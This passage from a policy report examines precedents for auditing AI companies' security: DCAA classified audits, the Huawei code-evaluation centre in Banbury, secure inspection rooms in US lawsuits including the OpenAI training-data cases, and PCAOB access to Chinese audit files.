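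The backlog that had crowded out secret work was largely gone by the end of fiscal 2018, according to GAO. DOD's 2024 policy also addresses several of the weaknesses, although it doesn't mention the audit. It requires the central office to keep a single record of who has access to each programme and which rooms are accredited. The office must also run a common process for giving people the information they need for activities such as DCAA audits, while limiting detailed briefings. DOD has loosened its rules on shared rooms. Its staff may now handle material from any special access programme in any accredited programme room, up to the room's approved classification level, and a sharing agreement may be necessary only if different authorities manage the work. Some of the mixing that the Inspector General criticised might therefore be allowed today.

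The detachment no longer exists as a separate unit. On July 1, 2025, its offices joined three new directorates, organised around the Army, Navy and Air Force, and would continue to audit classified work, according to DCAA's *Introducing the Land, Sea and Air Directorates* (2025). *Reorganized and Refocused* (Calabrese, 2026), a summary of a webinar with a DCAA representative, instead dates the whole reorganisation to October 1. On that day, Fix, a former DCAA manager, reported in *DCAA Says Good-Bye to Its Field Detachment* (2025) that the detachment had ended as a separate entity and that a few of its projects were going to headquarters temporarily. The detachment's offices probably moved first, and its own management disappeared later. The merger removes a layer of management, according to *DCAA Annual Update* (2026), a presentation by the accounting firm GRF.

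The merger could make secret contracts easier to find, because the same directorate now audits both a company's ordinary and classified work. It could also weaken security, since managers who deal mostly with unclassified audits are now responsible for some very secret ones. Fix expects some change in how they plan and carry out the classified work. Calabrese reports that DCAA also plans to start fewer audits of certain kinds on its own initiative and to wait for requests instead. This change may matter more, because if DCAA applies it to secret contracts, its auditors will depend even more on customers to tell them what there is to audit.

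## The British centre where cleared staff examined Huawei's source code

Unlike DCSA's inspectors and DCAA's auditors, who work for the US government, the cleared staff who inspected Huawei's software in Britain worked for Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. British phone and broadband networks relied on Huawei's equipment, and the British government worried that flaws in the software could let an attacker read people's traffic or shut a network down. Under an arrangement made in 2010, the cleared staff could examine the company's source code, the text its programmers write.

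The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned it, paid for it and employed its staff. Its facilities met the government's security standards, according to the *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) of the HCSEC Oversight Board, which later supervised the centre. Permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services must hold. Recruits worked under escort during their vetting, which typically took six months. Three of them failed it in 2017 and had to leave, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

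### Why the inspectors stayed on Huawei's payroll

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether Huawei's own employees could inspect Huawei independently. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Failing that, it wanted stronger oversight and a bigger government role in choosing them. The government responded that December with *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by Kim Darroch, the UK National Security Adviser. Under the review, the staff stayed at Huawei, but GCHQ took the lead in appointing the senior ones.

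Darroch's main reason was that the inspectors needed access to the equipment, the code and the engineers who had designed them, and he thought Huawei employees would get it more reliably than outsiders. Huawei also had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers whose parts and software went into its products, which would have complicated access for GCHQ staff. Finally, if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its British customers, taxpayers might have to pay for any commercial damage.

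AI companies also hold secrets belonging to chip makers, data suppliers and customers, so an evaluator on the payroll may be able to see material that an outside firm can't. Embedded evaluators paid by an AI company have the same conflict of interest as the centre's staff.

Darroch accepted that there appeared to be a conflict, but judged that the centre was independent enough in practice. He called Huawei's cooperation exemplary after some early difficulties, with software arriving promptly and full access to the design teams. In hindsight this was too generous. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre tried in 2011 to match the code it held to Huawei's products and failed, because a team at headquarters was sending only the code for features that British networks had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017,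 so the centre inspected incomplete code for its first six years or so. The reports contain no accusation that Huawei hid anything, but the main argument for having Huawei employ the inspectors was access, and the arrangement had not guaranteed it.

### Who checked the centre

Darroch also recommended an Oversight Board, which began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official, later the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, chaired the Board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and the network operators BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed.

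The NCSC approved the centre's programme each year after discussing priorities with the centre and the operators. Huawei's headquarters therefore couldn't steer the inspectors towards its best products. This protection weakened in 2020, when a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice in practice, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The Board objected but published no details.

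Each year, the NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters. The auditors held the same clearance as the centre's inspectors, and the Board's terms of reference required the government to pay for the audit. The auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and checked whether Huawei supplied what the inspectors asked for.

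They found no major concerns, but they did find some smaller ones. In 2019 Huawei was late in delivering on 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests. Huawei also received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did, and the centre changed its software to prevent this. The letter in which Huawei gave the centre's managing director control of money, hiring and purchasing expired at the end of 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one. The inspectors' independence therefore depended partly on Huawei continuing to renew the letter.

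Ernst & Young did not assess the quality of the inspections, who could enter the building, or who could log in to its computers, so their clean results can't show how well the centre guarded Huawei's code. But when the centre moved to new premises in 2018, government security teams judged the building secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). An AI company could reasonably ask for the same right to approve any room that held its secrets, even if the government had vetted the people working there, as it had at the centre.

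The last layer was the Board's annual public report. Board members had to keep what they learned confidential, and Huawei could argue that a matter was commercially sensitive. The Board would take that argument into account only if it could still report the risks to Britain. From 2018 to 2021 the reports had no secret annex, so readers got the Board's full assessment. The only code they saw was a couple of lines that the 2019 report reproduced as examples of bad practice.

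### What the inspectors found

The centre ran two main kinds of test. A product evaluation examined one piece of equipment by itself, while a solution evaluation examined how an operator had combined several Huawei products in its network.

| Year of work | Staff at year end | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not stated | 27 | 3 | "Significant number" |
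| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | Several hundred, including other issues |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | Significantly more than in 2018 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | No total given |

In its report on 2017, the Board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that code was difficult to match to products. Another was that many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system made by a different company. Normal support for that system would end in 2020, but Huawei expected to keep some of the products in service for longer. The NCSC discovered this problem, which Huawei had not noticed, on a visit to the company's headquarters in Shenzhen.

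In Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described its process for managing software components and presented evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had engineers search for it in Huawei's live development database. They found an unmanageable number of approved versions, some with known vulnerabilities. Huawei's prepared evidence had not shown this problem, which is a good reason to let auditors choose what to test on the day.

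The centre also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL and 304 partial ones. The newer version had only 6 full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

Some of the source code was misleading as well as untidy. Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data in memory using safe functions, which check that the data will fit. The inspectors found lines that redefined a safe function's name so that it called an unsafe function, which skips that check. A reviewer who searched for the unsafe function's name could miss this. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it. On one circuit board that handled traffic from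 outside the network, about 11 per cent of direct calls to memory-copying functions were to unsafe ones.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take extraordinary steps to protect themselves. Huawei repaired the flaws but in doing so added a command that could switch off other layers of protection. The total number of vulnerabilities found also rose that year. The NCSC attributed the rise to more effective inspectors and some particularly badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. A count of flaws depends on how hard the inspectors look, so it would be a poor way to compare AI companies with different auditors.

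The results for 2020 were better in some respects. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. By the end of the year, Huawei and the operators had dealt with 52 per cent of the boards with the old operating system, another 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining quarter still needed attention. But the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security. The centre also completed far fewer product evaluations, because pandemic restrictions limited how many people could be in the secure building where its core work had to take place.

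The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Even so, an attacker can exploit an accidental defect as easily as a deliberate one.

### Matching the inspected code to the running software

Suppose a router's source code contains a rule that only someone with the right password can change its settings. An inspector in Banbury reads the rule and finds nothing wrong. But the router in a telephone exchange runs a binary, a long file of numbers that a compiler program produces from source code, and people find binaries very hard to read. If someone at Huawei had made the binary from a different copy of the source code, with an extra rule that lets in anyone who types "sesame", the inspector's report would still describe the Banbury copy accurately but would be useless as a guide to the router.

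To rule this out, the inspector can compile the approved source code with the same compiler and compare the result with the file on the router. If they match, the extra rule can't have come from a different version of the source code. The inspector must also check the compiler and other tools, since a compromised compiler could add the rule.

The comparison is difficult because two builds of the same source code can differ even when nobody has tampered with either. A compiler may, for example, write the time of day into the file or arrange the pieces in a different order each time. The inspector then faces thousands of differences, and the "sesame" rule could be among them. The NCSC therefore asked for binary equivalence, which allows the two files to differ as long as the inspectors can easily explain every difference.

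Huawei's software build process made this nearly impossible at first. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some had several copies of the same tool, and some tools gave different results each time they ran. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre couldn't easily recreate many of these set-ups in Banbury.

In 2017 the centre and Huawei's engineers got one product for broadband networks to build the same way each time. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions their networks couldn't accommodate. Huawei supplied binaries for three more pilot products in 2018, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of the year. By then the NCSC had concluded that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch instead of trying to match products one at a time.

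This limited what the HCSEC Oversight Board could promise. The centre could list the flaws in the code it had read, but nobody could be confident that Britain's networks ran that code, or that a repair to one version had reached the others. In 2019 Britain's four operators were running five versions of the software for Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said that all five came from a single worldwide product line, but the Board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre couldn't rely on inspections in other countries.

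Results then improved. The centre matched eight builds in 2019, and in 2020 the Board again reported eight that met the standard. Huawei promised matching builds for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC had doubted that matching would last, because it was still a special project for Britain and not a normal result of how Huawei worked. A match also doesn't show that the code is good, since very bad source code can be compiled accurately too.

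An AI company's auditor would have a similar problem. The auditor might read the current rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights, while the servers holding the weights still enforce last year's version. A live test with a dummy file avoids part of this problem, and cryptographic proof of which software is running could help with the rest.

### Damaging findings and slow repairs

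As far as the public record shows, the arrangement protected Huawei's code. The annual reports from 2018 to 2021 mention no leak, although the independence audits didn't examine the centre's own access controls. The reports were still harsh on Huawei. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the American law firm Skadden, called that year's report the most detailed public expression of concern about security flaws in Huawei products by any national government. The Board, which included Huawei representatives, approved all four reports unanimously. Evidently, an inspection can produce critical findings even when it takes place in the company's own building and the inspectors are on its payroll.

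The Board also published much more about one named company than DCSA does about any American contractor. It identified which Huawei products had problems and which outdated components they contained, and disclosed that known vulnerabilities remained. Some of this could help an attacker, but the Board argued that it needed the detail to justify its verdict and to warn operators that had no seat on the Board. It also pointed out that most British operators had designed their networks so that outsiders couldn't easily reach the equipment.

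An AI company would probably worry more about such a report than about the inspection itself. The report could describe the company's access controls at roughly this level of detail. It could say, for instance, that emergency accounts bypass the second approval, without naming them. The company would need time to fix the problem before publication, and the public would still learn that it had existed.

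In 2016 Huawei rejected a report from the centre that described many of the problems with its build process. By the end of 2018 it had accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The Board welcomed the money but called it a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". It had asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. The document Huawei sent in October 2018 mostly described how its existing processes were supposed to work. The company got another four weeks but made no substantial progress. A year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan for the wider changes. The Board recalled that Huawei had made similar promises in 2012, with no visible result.

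Huawei usually fixed the specific flaws the centre reported, but it didn't change the working practices that kept producing them. The Board had little power to make it do so, because it could publish criticism but had no say over what the operators bought. In an emergency, the NCSC could direct repairs to equipment already in Britain. An American contractor can lose its classified work if it fails its inspection, whereas Huawei could receive a terrible report and keep its customers, at least until the government intervened for other reasons. An AI company might behave the same way if a bad audit brought only embarrassment.

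### Did the government want the flaws for itself?

The blogger Derek Jones mocked the 2019 report's praise for the centre's "world-class" researchers. He had heard of serious problems in attracting good software engineers, who can earn much more in industry. The Board admitted that few people had both the necessary skills and a background that would pass the vetting.

More seriously, sceptics suspected that the government wanted to find flaws in Huawei's equipment so that it could use them. GCHQ spies on foreign communications as well as defending British ones, and by 2013 the equipment was in use in 140 countries, so an unrepaired flaw would be valuable to the agency.

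The reporting rules give this suspicion some support. Since 2012 the centre has normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, when a flaw is of national significance, it may delay giving Huawei the full details. The HCSEC Oversight Board says this happened in 2019, and that such delays are meant to let Britain assess the danger and protect its networks first. That explanation is reasonable, since an operator can often block an attack before the manufacturer has a fix. An agency that wanted to hoard flaws would also have little apparent reason to report hundreds of them to Huawei and complain in public about slow repairs. The reports contain no evidence that GCHQ exploited any of the flaws abroad, but they probably wouldn't include such evidence if it existed.

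AI companies could have the same fear about auditors from an intelligence agency. A rule that the company receives every finding immediately would address much of that fear. The British exception probably made sense for telephone networks, where the operators needed protection from flaws in another company's product. There would be less reason for it in an audit of an AI company's own systems, because the company itself would have to fix any flaws.

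### What became of the centre

American sanctions changed the centre more than its own findings did. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and later added Huawei's British subsidiary. The centre, which belonged to that subsidiary, began to have trouble getting testing tools and equipment. On November 1, 2020 it moved to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a new company that Huawei owned indirectly and that was not on the list.

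By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. It announced the decision in July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions. The NCSC worried that the new sanctions would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about some future Huawei products. Legal notices in 2022 immediately banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks and required operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*. Huawei could still have a limited role in fibre broadband networks.

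The 2021 report appears to have been the last one published. Almost two years later, City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* said that the centre was still working but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. It cited the Telegraph, which had attributed the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, the minister then responsible for telecoms. In June 2024, while Huawei's equipment was still in use, the government said that the Oversight Board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

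CorpSignals' business directory page *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company that holds the centre as still active, at an address in Banbury. According to the page, the company filed accounts for 2024 and a routine annual statement in December 2025. These filings don't show whether anyone there still reads Huawei's code.

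## Secure rooms for source code and training data in American lawsuits

Unlike Huawei, whose own employees read its code in Banbury, companies in American lawsuits often have to show their code to experts who work for a rival. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, in a stage called discovery. To limit the harm from disclosure, the judge issues a protective order, which sets out who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

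Companies object to sharing secrets in lawsuits much as AI companies object to auditors. In 2013, Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal wrote that companies in patent cases repeatedly resist giving secrets to a competitor's lawyers, and that courts repeatedly reassure them that a protective order will keep the secrets safe, according to Fortune (2013). He was writing about a dispute between Apple and Samsung in which a protective order had failed to do so.

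### The rules of the room

The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for the two sides to adapt, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. It sorts secrets into three levels, the highest of which is optional and covers source code. According to a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, such orders must keep highly sensitive material away from the people who make a rival's competitive decisions. A company's managers and engineers therefore can't read the other side's code, but its outside lawyers and hired experts can.

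Suppose a phone maker claims that a rival's camera software uses its patented method of sharpening photographs, and hires an engineer to read the rival's code. The engineer can't be a past or present employee of either company or of their competitors, or expect to become one. The phone maker must send the rival the engineer's CV and the names of everyone who has paid for the engineer's expertise in the past five years. The rival can use these to check whether the engineer has advised another phone maker, and has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides, and the rival has to prove that the risk of showing the engineer its code outweighs the phone maker's need to do so.

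The engineer reads the code on a secured computer in a secured room, usually at the office of the rival's lawyers. The computer has no connection to the internet or to other machines, which prevents the engineer from sending the code out and hackers from accessing it remotely. The engineer may not copy code onto any device. The rival's staff may watch to prevent copying, but not to learn what the phone maker is looking for.

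The engineer can ask for paper copies of limited passages for use in court documents, but can't print the program to read at home. Someone who stole those pages would have only fragments of the program, and would have to retype them to run them. The phone maker's side must lock the pages away, leave them unscanned, and record everyone who inspects the code. If a passage leaks, the court can use that record to draw up a short list of people to question.

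The engineer's memory is harder to control. The engineer might notice an unreleased feature in the code and help the phone maker write a patent application that covers it, so the phone maker could sue again when the feature came out. An optional clause prevents this by barring anyone who has seen the most secret material from helping to write patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. A note in the model order suggests that the parties may also restrict an expert's other work while the case continues.

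The model order does not stop the engineer from joining another phone maker once the case is over, although the duty to keep the secrets continues. An AI company that fears capability reconstruction would also want a ban on working for rivals. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* already forbids subcontractors' staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval.

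The court can punish a breach of the order as contempt. The engineer acknowledges this in an undertaking signed under penalty of perjury, and the court keeps its power over the engineer after the case ends. Anyone who discovers a leak must report it immediately and try to retrieve the copies. Within 60 days of the end of the case, each side must return or destroy the other's secrets and certify that it has done so. But the lawyers may keep their experts' reports, even if these contain secrets.

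### How Apple's licence terms reached Samsung

One such report caused the breach in the Apple case. Apple had sued Samsung over patents and product design, and Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, analysed Apple's confidential licence agreements with Nokia, Ericsson and others in his report. Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was allowed to read the terms, but Samsung was not. According to the ABA Journal, a junior lawyer working late in March 2012 missed some of the terms when blacking them out of the report.

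According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015), the firm then put the report on a file server and emailed instructions for opening it to more than 90 Samsung employees. Over the following months, more than 200 people received terms they had no right to see.

The firm noticed the mistake in December 2012, after emailing the report to Samsung again. It asked the recipient to delete that email and did nothing else. Two weeks later it sent Samsung a properly redacted copy, along with an email chain that showed exactly where the secrets were in the older versions. Samsung staff then discussed the Ericsson terms while preparing for an arbitration against Ericsson. In June 2013, Samsung executive Seungho Ahn told Nokia the terms of its own deal with Apple during negotiations.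 He said he had learned them from Samsung's lawyers and that "all information leaks". He later said he had been joking and that his figure was an estimate from public information.

Quinn Emanuel told Nokia about the leak only after Nokia went to court in July. Samsung did not let Apple's outside lawyers tell Apple until August, about 16 months after the report first went out.

Grewal excused the original slip but not the hundreds of violations that followed. In June 2014 he ordered Samsung and the firm to pay Nokia $1,145,027.95 and Apple $893,825.77, which covered only the legal costs of pursuing the breach. Apple and Nokia had wanted heavier penalties, which Grewal called "ridiculously overbroad", according to the ABA Journal's *Judge sanctions Samsung and counsel over release of confidential info* (2014).

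The secrets leaked from a document that an expert had written about them, not from a guarded room. The document circulated under much looser control than the material in such a room. An AI auditor's draft report would carry the same risk.

The case also suggests that breaches are hard to detect, since Nokia found out only because Ahn told it. The patent law blog Patently-O (2014) argued that people won't take reasonable care to obey protective orders, because a breach will probably go undetected and very little happens if it is discovered. This is one lawyer's opinion, not a count of breaches, and a count would be hard to trust because it would miss the undetected ones.

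### AI companies open their training data

AI companies have accepted similar rooms in copyright cases. In September 2024 OpenAI reached an agreement with a group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, who had sued it for training its models on their books. Futurism called it the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data. The authors' representatives could read the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no network connection. They had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement, and they could not copy any data into their notes, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the terms.

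The court later went beyond letting the authors view data and ordered OpenAI to give them one complete dataset, known as English Colang, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The court also kept the dataset's size and technical details secret, and told the two sides to file a new security plan under seal, so the public can't read it.

Two agreements from early 2025 show the usual terms in full. Anthropic and a group of book authors submitted the first, *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), to the US District Court for the Northern District of California for a judge's approval. The second, *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), came from The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and covers data that Microsoft held. A judge in the US District Court for the Southern District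 of New York approved it.

| Term | Anthropic, February 2025 | Microsoft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Training data and source code | Data for the later training of OpenAI's models |
| Place | Anthropic's San Francisco office, or a secure site of its choice | A secure site of Microsoft's choice |
| Notice of a visit | Five business days, after the first visit | Five days |
| Notice of each new inspector | Three days | Five business days |
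| Notice of extra software | Five days | Seven days |
| Deadline to supply copies or object | Five business days | Seven business days |

Both agreements require inspectors to leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside and to sign a daily log with their entry and exit times. The company may watch them only from outside the room. To request a copy of something, inspectors save it in a folder called "Print Request", with the file name and line numbers. The company then supplies the copy or objects, and a judge settles any dispute the two sides can't resolve.

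The Microsoft order forbids inspectors from copying training data into their notes, but lets them record statistics, such as the number of matches for a newspaper's articles. The same rule would suit an audit of access controls. The auditor could record how many people can copy the weights without a second approval, but not their names.

### Searching OpenAI's data for newspaper articles

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and the New York Daily News and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers needed to know which of their articles were in OpenAI's training data. In a joint letter to the judge on November 1, 2024, they and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of how the search of that data was going.

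OpenAI had offered the data for inspection in June, but the two sides didn't agree on rules until October 4. The publishers blamed the delay on months of negotiation. OpenAI replied that the final rules were effectively the ones it had proposed months earlier. By the date of the letter, the inspection was in its third week, and the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on it. They had found millions of the publishers' works but said they were far from finished.

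Part of the difficulty was the size of the data, which ran to hundreds of terabytes. A laptop typically holds one or two. OpenAI said it had built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on larger hardware) and installed hundreds of software tools on it. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused some of their software and shut down searches in progress. OpenAI said the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with badly formed searches, and had asked for mapping and audio tools as well as software that didn't exist.

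*OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (TechCrunch, 2024) reports that the publishers told the court OpenAI's engineers had erased their search data from one of two virtual machines on November 14. By the time they told the court, their team had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but the folder structure was damaged. The publishers didn't accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose, and OpenAI denied that it had deleted any evidence. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the publishers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost.

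A company that hosts an inspection on its own machines also holds the inspectors' work. An AI auditor should be able to save results every day, perhaps with a law firm that both sides trust, so that a careless engineer at the company can't delete them.

### What the room didn't show

In the 2024 letter, OpenAI said it had invited the publishers to search its data themselves because it couldn't easily identify their articles there. It also offered to run some of their more clearly defined searches. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented what it could search. They said they learned this when they questioned an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, under oath for a second time. By their account, the court had ordered the second session because he was unprepared for the first and OpenAI had obstructed it. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating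 the World (2026) quotes this passage of the motion, but a redaction covers what Monaco admitted.

The publishers also accused OpenAI of deleting logs of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI had previously denied wrongdoing in the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told the two sides to propose a timetable for their written arguments.

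If the publishers are right, they spent heavily on searches that OpenAI could have done itself. An auditor of access controls could likewise waste time reading permission files one by one when the company already has a tool that lists everyone who can open a given file. The auditor should ask the engineers which tools they have, and the engineers should face a penalty for a false answer.

Inspectors in a secure room also can't see what a company removed before their visit. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages on topics including its deletion of material from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). If an executive deleted the log entries for a secret model before an audit, staff messages might be the only remaining evidence.

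In November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that this invaded its users' privacy and that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that OpenAI hadn't explained why the protective order and the removal of identifying details weren't enough to protect users' privacy. OpenAI had spent two and a half months removing those details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider in December. In March 2026 she ordered the release of 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

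In early November 2026, almost three years after the Times sued, the court still hadn't ruled on requests to decide the main questions without a trial (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By July, the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity (O'Brien and Noveck 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

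### Using such a room to check access controls

These rooms are the best precedent so far for addressing companies' fear that rivals will learn their secrets, because the people inside often work for a rival. An independent auditor has less reason to misuse what they see than an engineer paid by a competitor to help win a case. Companies also seem to think that such orders can protect details of their security defences. In *Doe v. Kaiser Found. Health Plan*, the health company Kaiser asked for the stricter California order partly because the other side wanted information about Kaiser's website that "could lead to security risks".

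Such a room could hold much of the evidence about access controls. Permission lists, system settings and a sample of logs are far smaller than OpenAI's training data, and an auditor could probably read them in days. But as with Huawei's software, the auditor would need to know that these copies matched the live systems. The live test with a dummy file would also have to take place outside the room, on the company's own network.

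The notice periods would need to change as well. Five days' warning makes little difference to an archive of old newspaper articles, but an administrator can remove an improper permission in a minute and restore it after the visit. The auditor would need to arrive unannounced or see a record of every permission change over the previous months.

Lawsuits are a poor way to give auditors access. A court orders only disclosure relevant to a legal claim, so someone would need grounds to sue over a company's access controls. Those grounds would probably arise only after an insider had misused a model and an outsider had found out. The inspectors also work for one side and look for evidence that helps it. The publishers searching OpenAI's files, for example, had no reason to note who at the company could open them.

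The public usually learns little directly from the room, because the inspectors' notes stay secret and the parties redact their filings. But a judge has the final say on what is sealed. Under the California court's model order, anyone who wants to file a secret document under seal must show that the particular material deserves protection. If the judge refuses, the other side can put it on the public record. The other side can also challenge a "confidential" label at any time, and the company then has to justify the label. An audit contract could give a similar power to a retired judge, who would decide whether a sentence such as "three people can each copy the weights alone" would help a thief or merely embarrass the company.

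## American inspectors reading Chinese audit files in Hong Kong

For years, no American authority could get accountants in China to open their files. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It reads the working papers from a sample of each firm's audits to check whether the accountants did their job. Foreign firms also have to submit to these inspections, and by 2020 the PCAOB had inspected firms in more than 50 places outside the United States. The Chinese government wouldn't allow inspections in China because, it said, the papers might contain state secrets.

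In the 18 months to May 2020, 17 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 195 companies with a combined value of about $1.7 trillion, according to *Report on Protecting United States Investors from Significant Risks from Chinese Companies* (2020), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. A Chinese law that took effect in March 2020 made the refusal explicit. It barred foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence in China themselves, and barred anyone there from giving them documents without official approval.

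### Partial access before 2022

Chinese and Hong Kong firms first turned the inspectors away in 2007. William Duhnke, then the PCAOB's chairman, described what followed in a letter published by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. In 2013 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a memorandum on investigations of suspected bad audits. The Chinese authorities then sent only a few documents, which were late and incomplete, and stopped sending any in 2015. They never let the PCAOB take testimony from anyone on the mainland.

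In October 2015 Chinese negotiators also asked for a veto over which audits the inspectors could read. They said state-owned companies were off limits, and later added the technology companies Baidu and Alibaba. They eventually softened their position on private companies, but in September 2019 they still refused to open the audits of state-owned ones.

The PCAOB got one trial inspection, of an audit of a large company that wasn't state-owned. Chinese officials withheld some of the papers and blacked out parts of many others, citing national security or state secrets. They later acknowledged that the blacked-out information didn't, on its face, raise such concerns, but they still wouldn't restore it, and the inspectors couldn't finish. In an American lawsuit, the opposing party could have asked a judge to overrule the redactions. Duhnke had asked China for a quick way to challenge redactions,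 but China's next proposal didn't include one.

That proposal came in April 2020, during the accounting scandal at the Chinese coffee chain Luckin. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) suggested joint inspections, with both sides agreeing on their scope, according to Caixin Global's *US Financial Regulators Release Report Detailing Dispute With Chinese Counterparts* (2020). According to the covering letter, the PCAOB could choose audits freely, but under the proposal itself "both sides" would determine which ones to inspect. Duhnke rejected it. None of the PCAOB's agreements with other countries required the two sides to agree on which audits to inspect.

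China also insisted on reviewing the papers before the Americans saw them. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) reports that other countries had similar legal requirements, and that the PCAOB had managed to work with them through more than 20 agreements. An AI company could also reasonably ask to review its files before an auditor does, provided that it can't quietly remove anything.

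### Whether the files held secrets

In May 2022 YJ Fischer, head of the international office at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the claim about state secrets "questionable at best". She said that working papers mostly consist of ledgers, lists of transactions, organisation charts and similar records, and should not contain information about national defence. The Beijing lawyer 李 (2022) reprinted her speech in full.

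Her notes to the speech give the example of an accountant's file that records how a company grants or removes access to its financial system, and whether it followed its own policy in doing so. The file doesn't usually contain the software, or anything that would let a reader into the company's network. Similarly, the papers that an AI company's auditor takes out of the building could record that two administrators can each approve their own request to copy the weights, but leave out the administrators' account names and the server's address.

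The Chinese objection had some merit, though. Fischer's own list of what the files may contain includes ownership details and important contracts with customers, suppliers and lenders. A state-owned company's contracts could reveal what the state is buying and from whom, and harmless details could together reveal a secret, as in the Field Detachment's notes. The strongest evidence against the objection comes from the trial inspection, where officials blacked out material that they couldn't defend as secret.

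### A price for refusing

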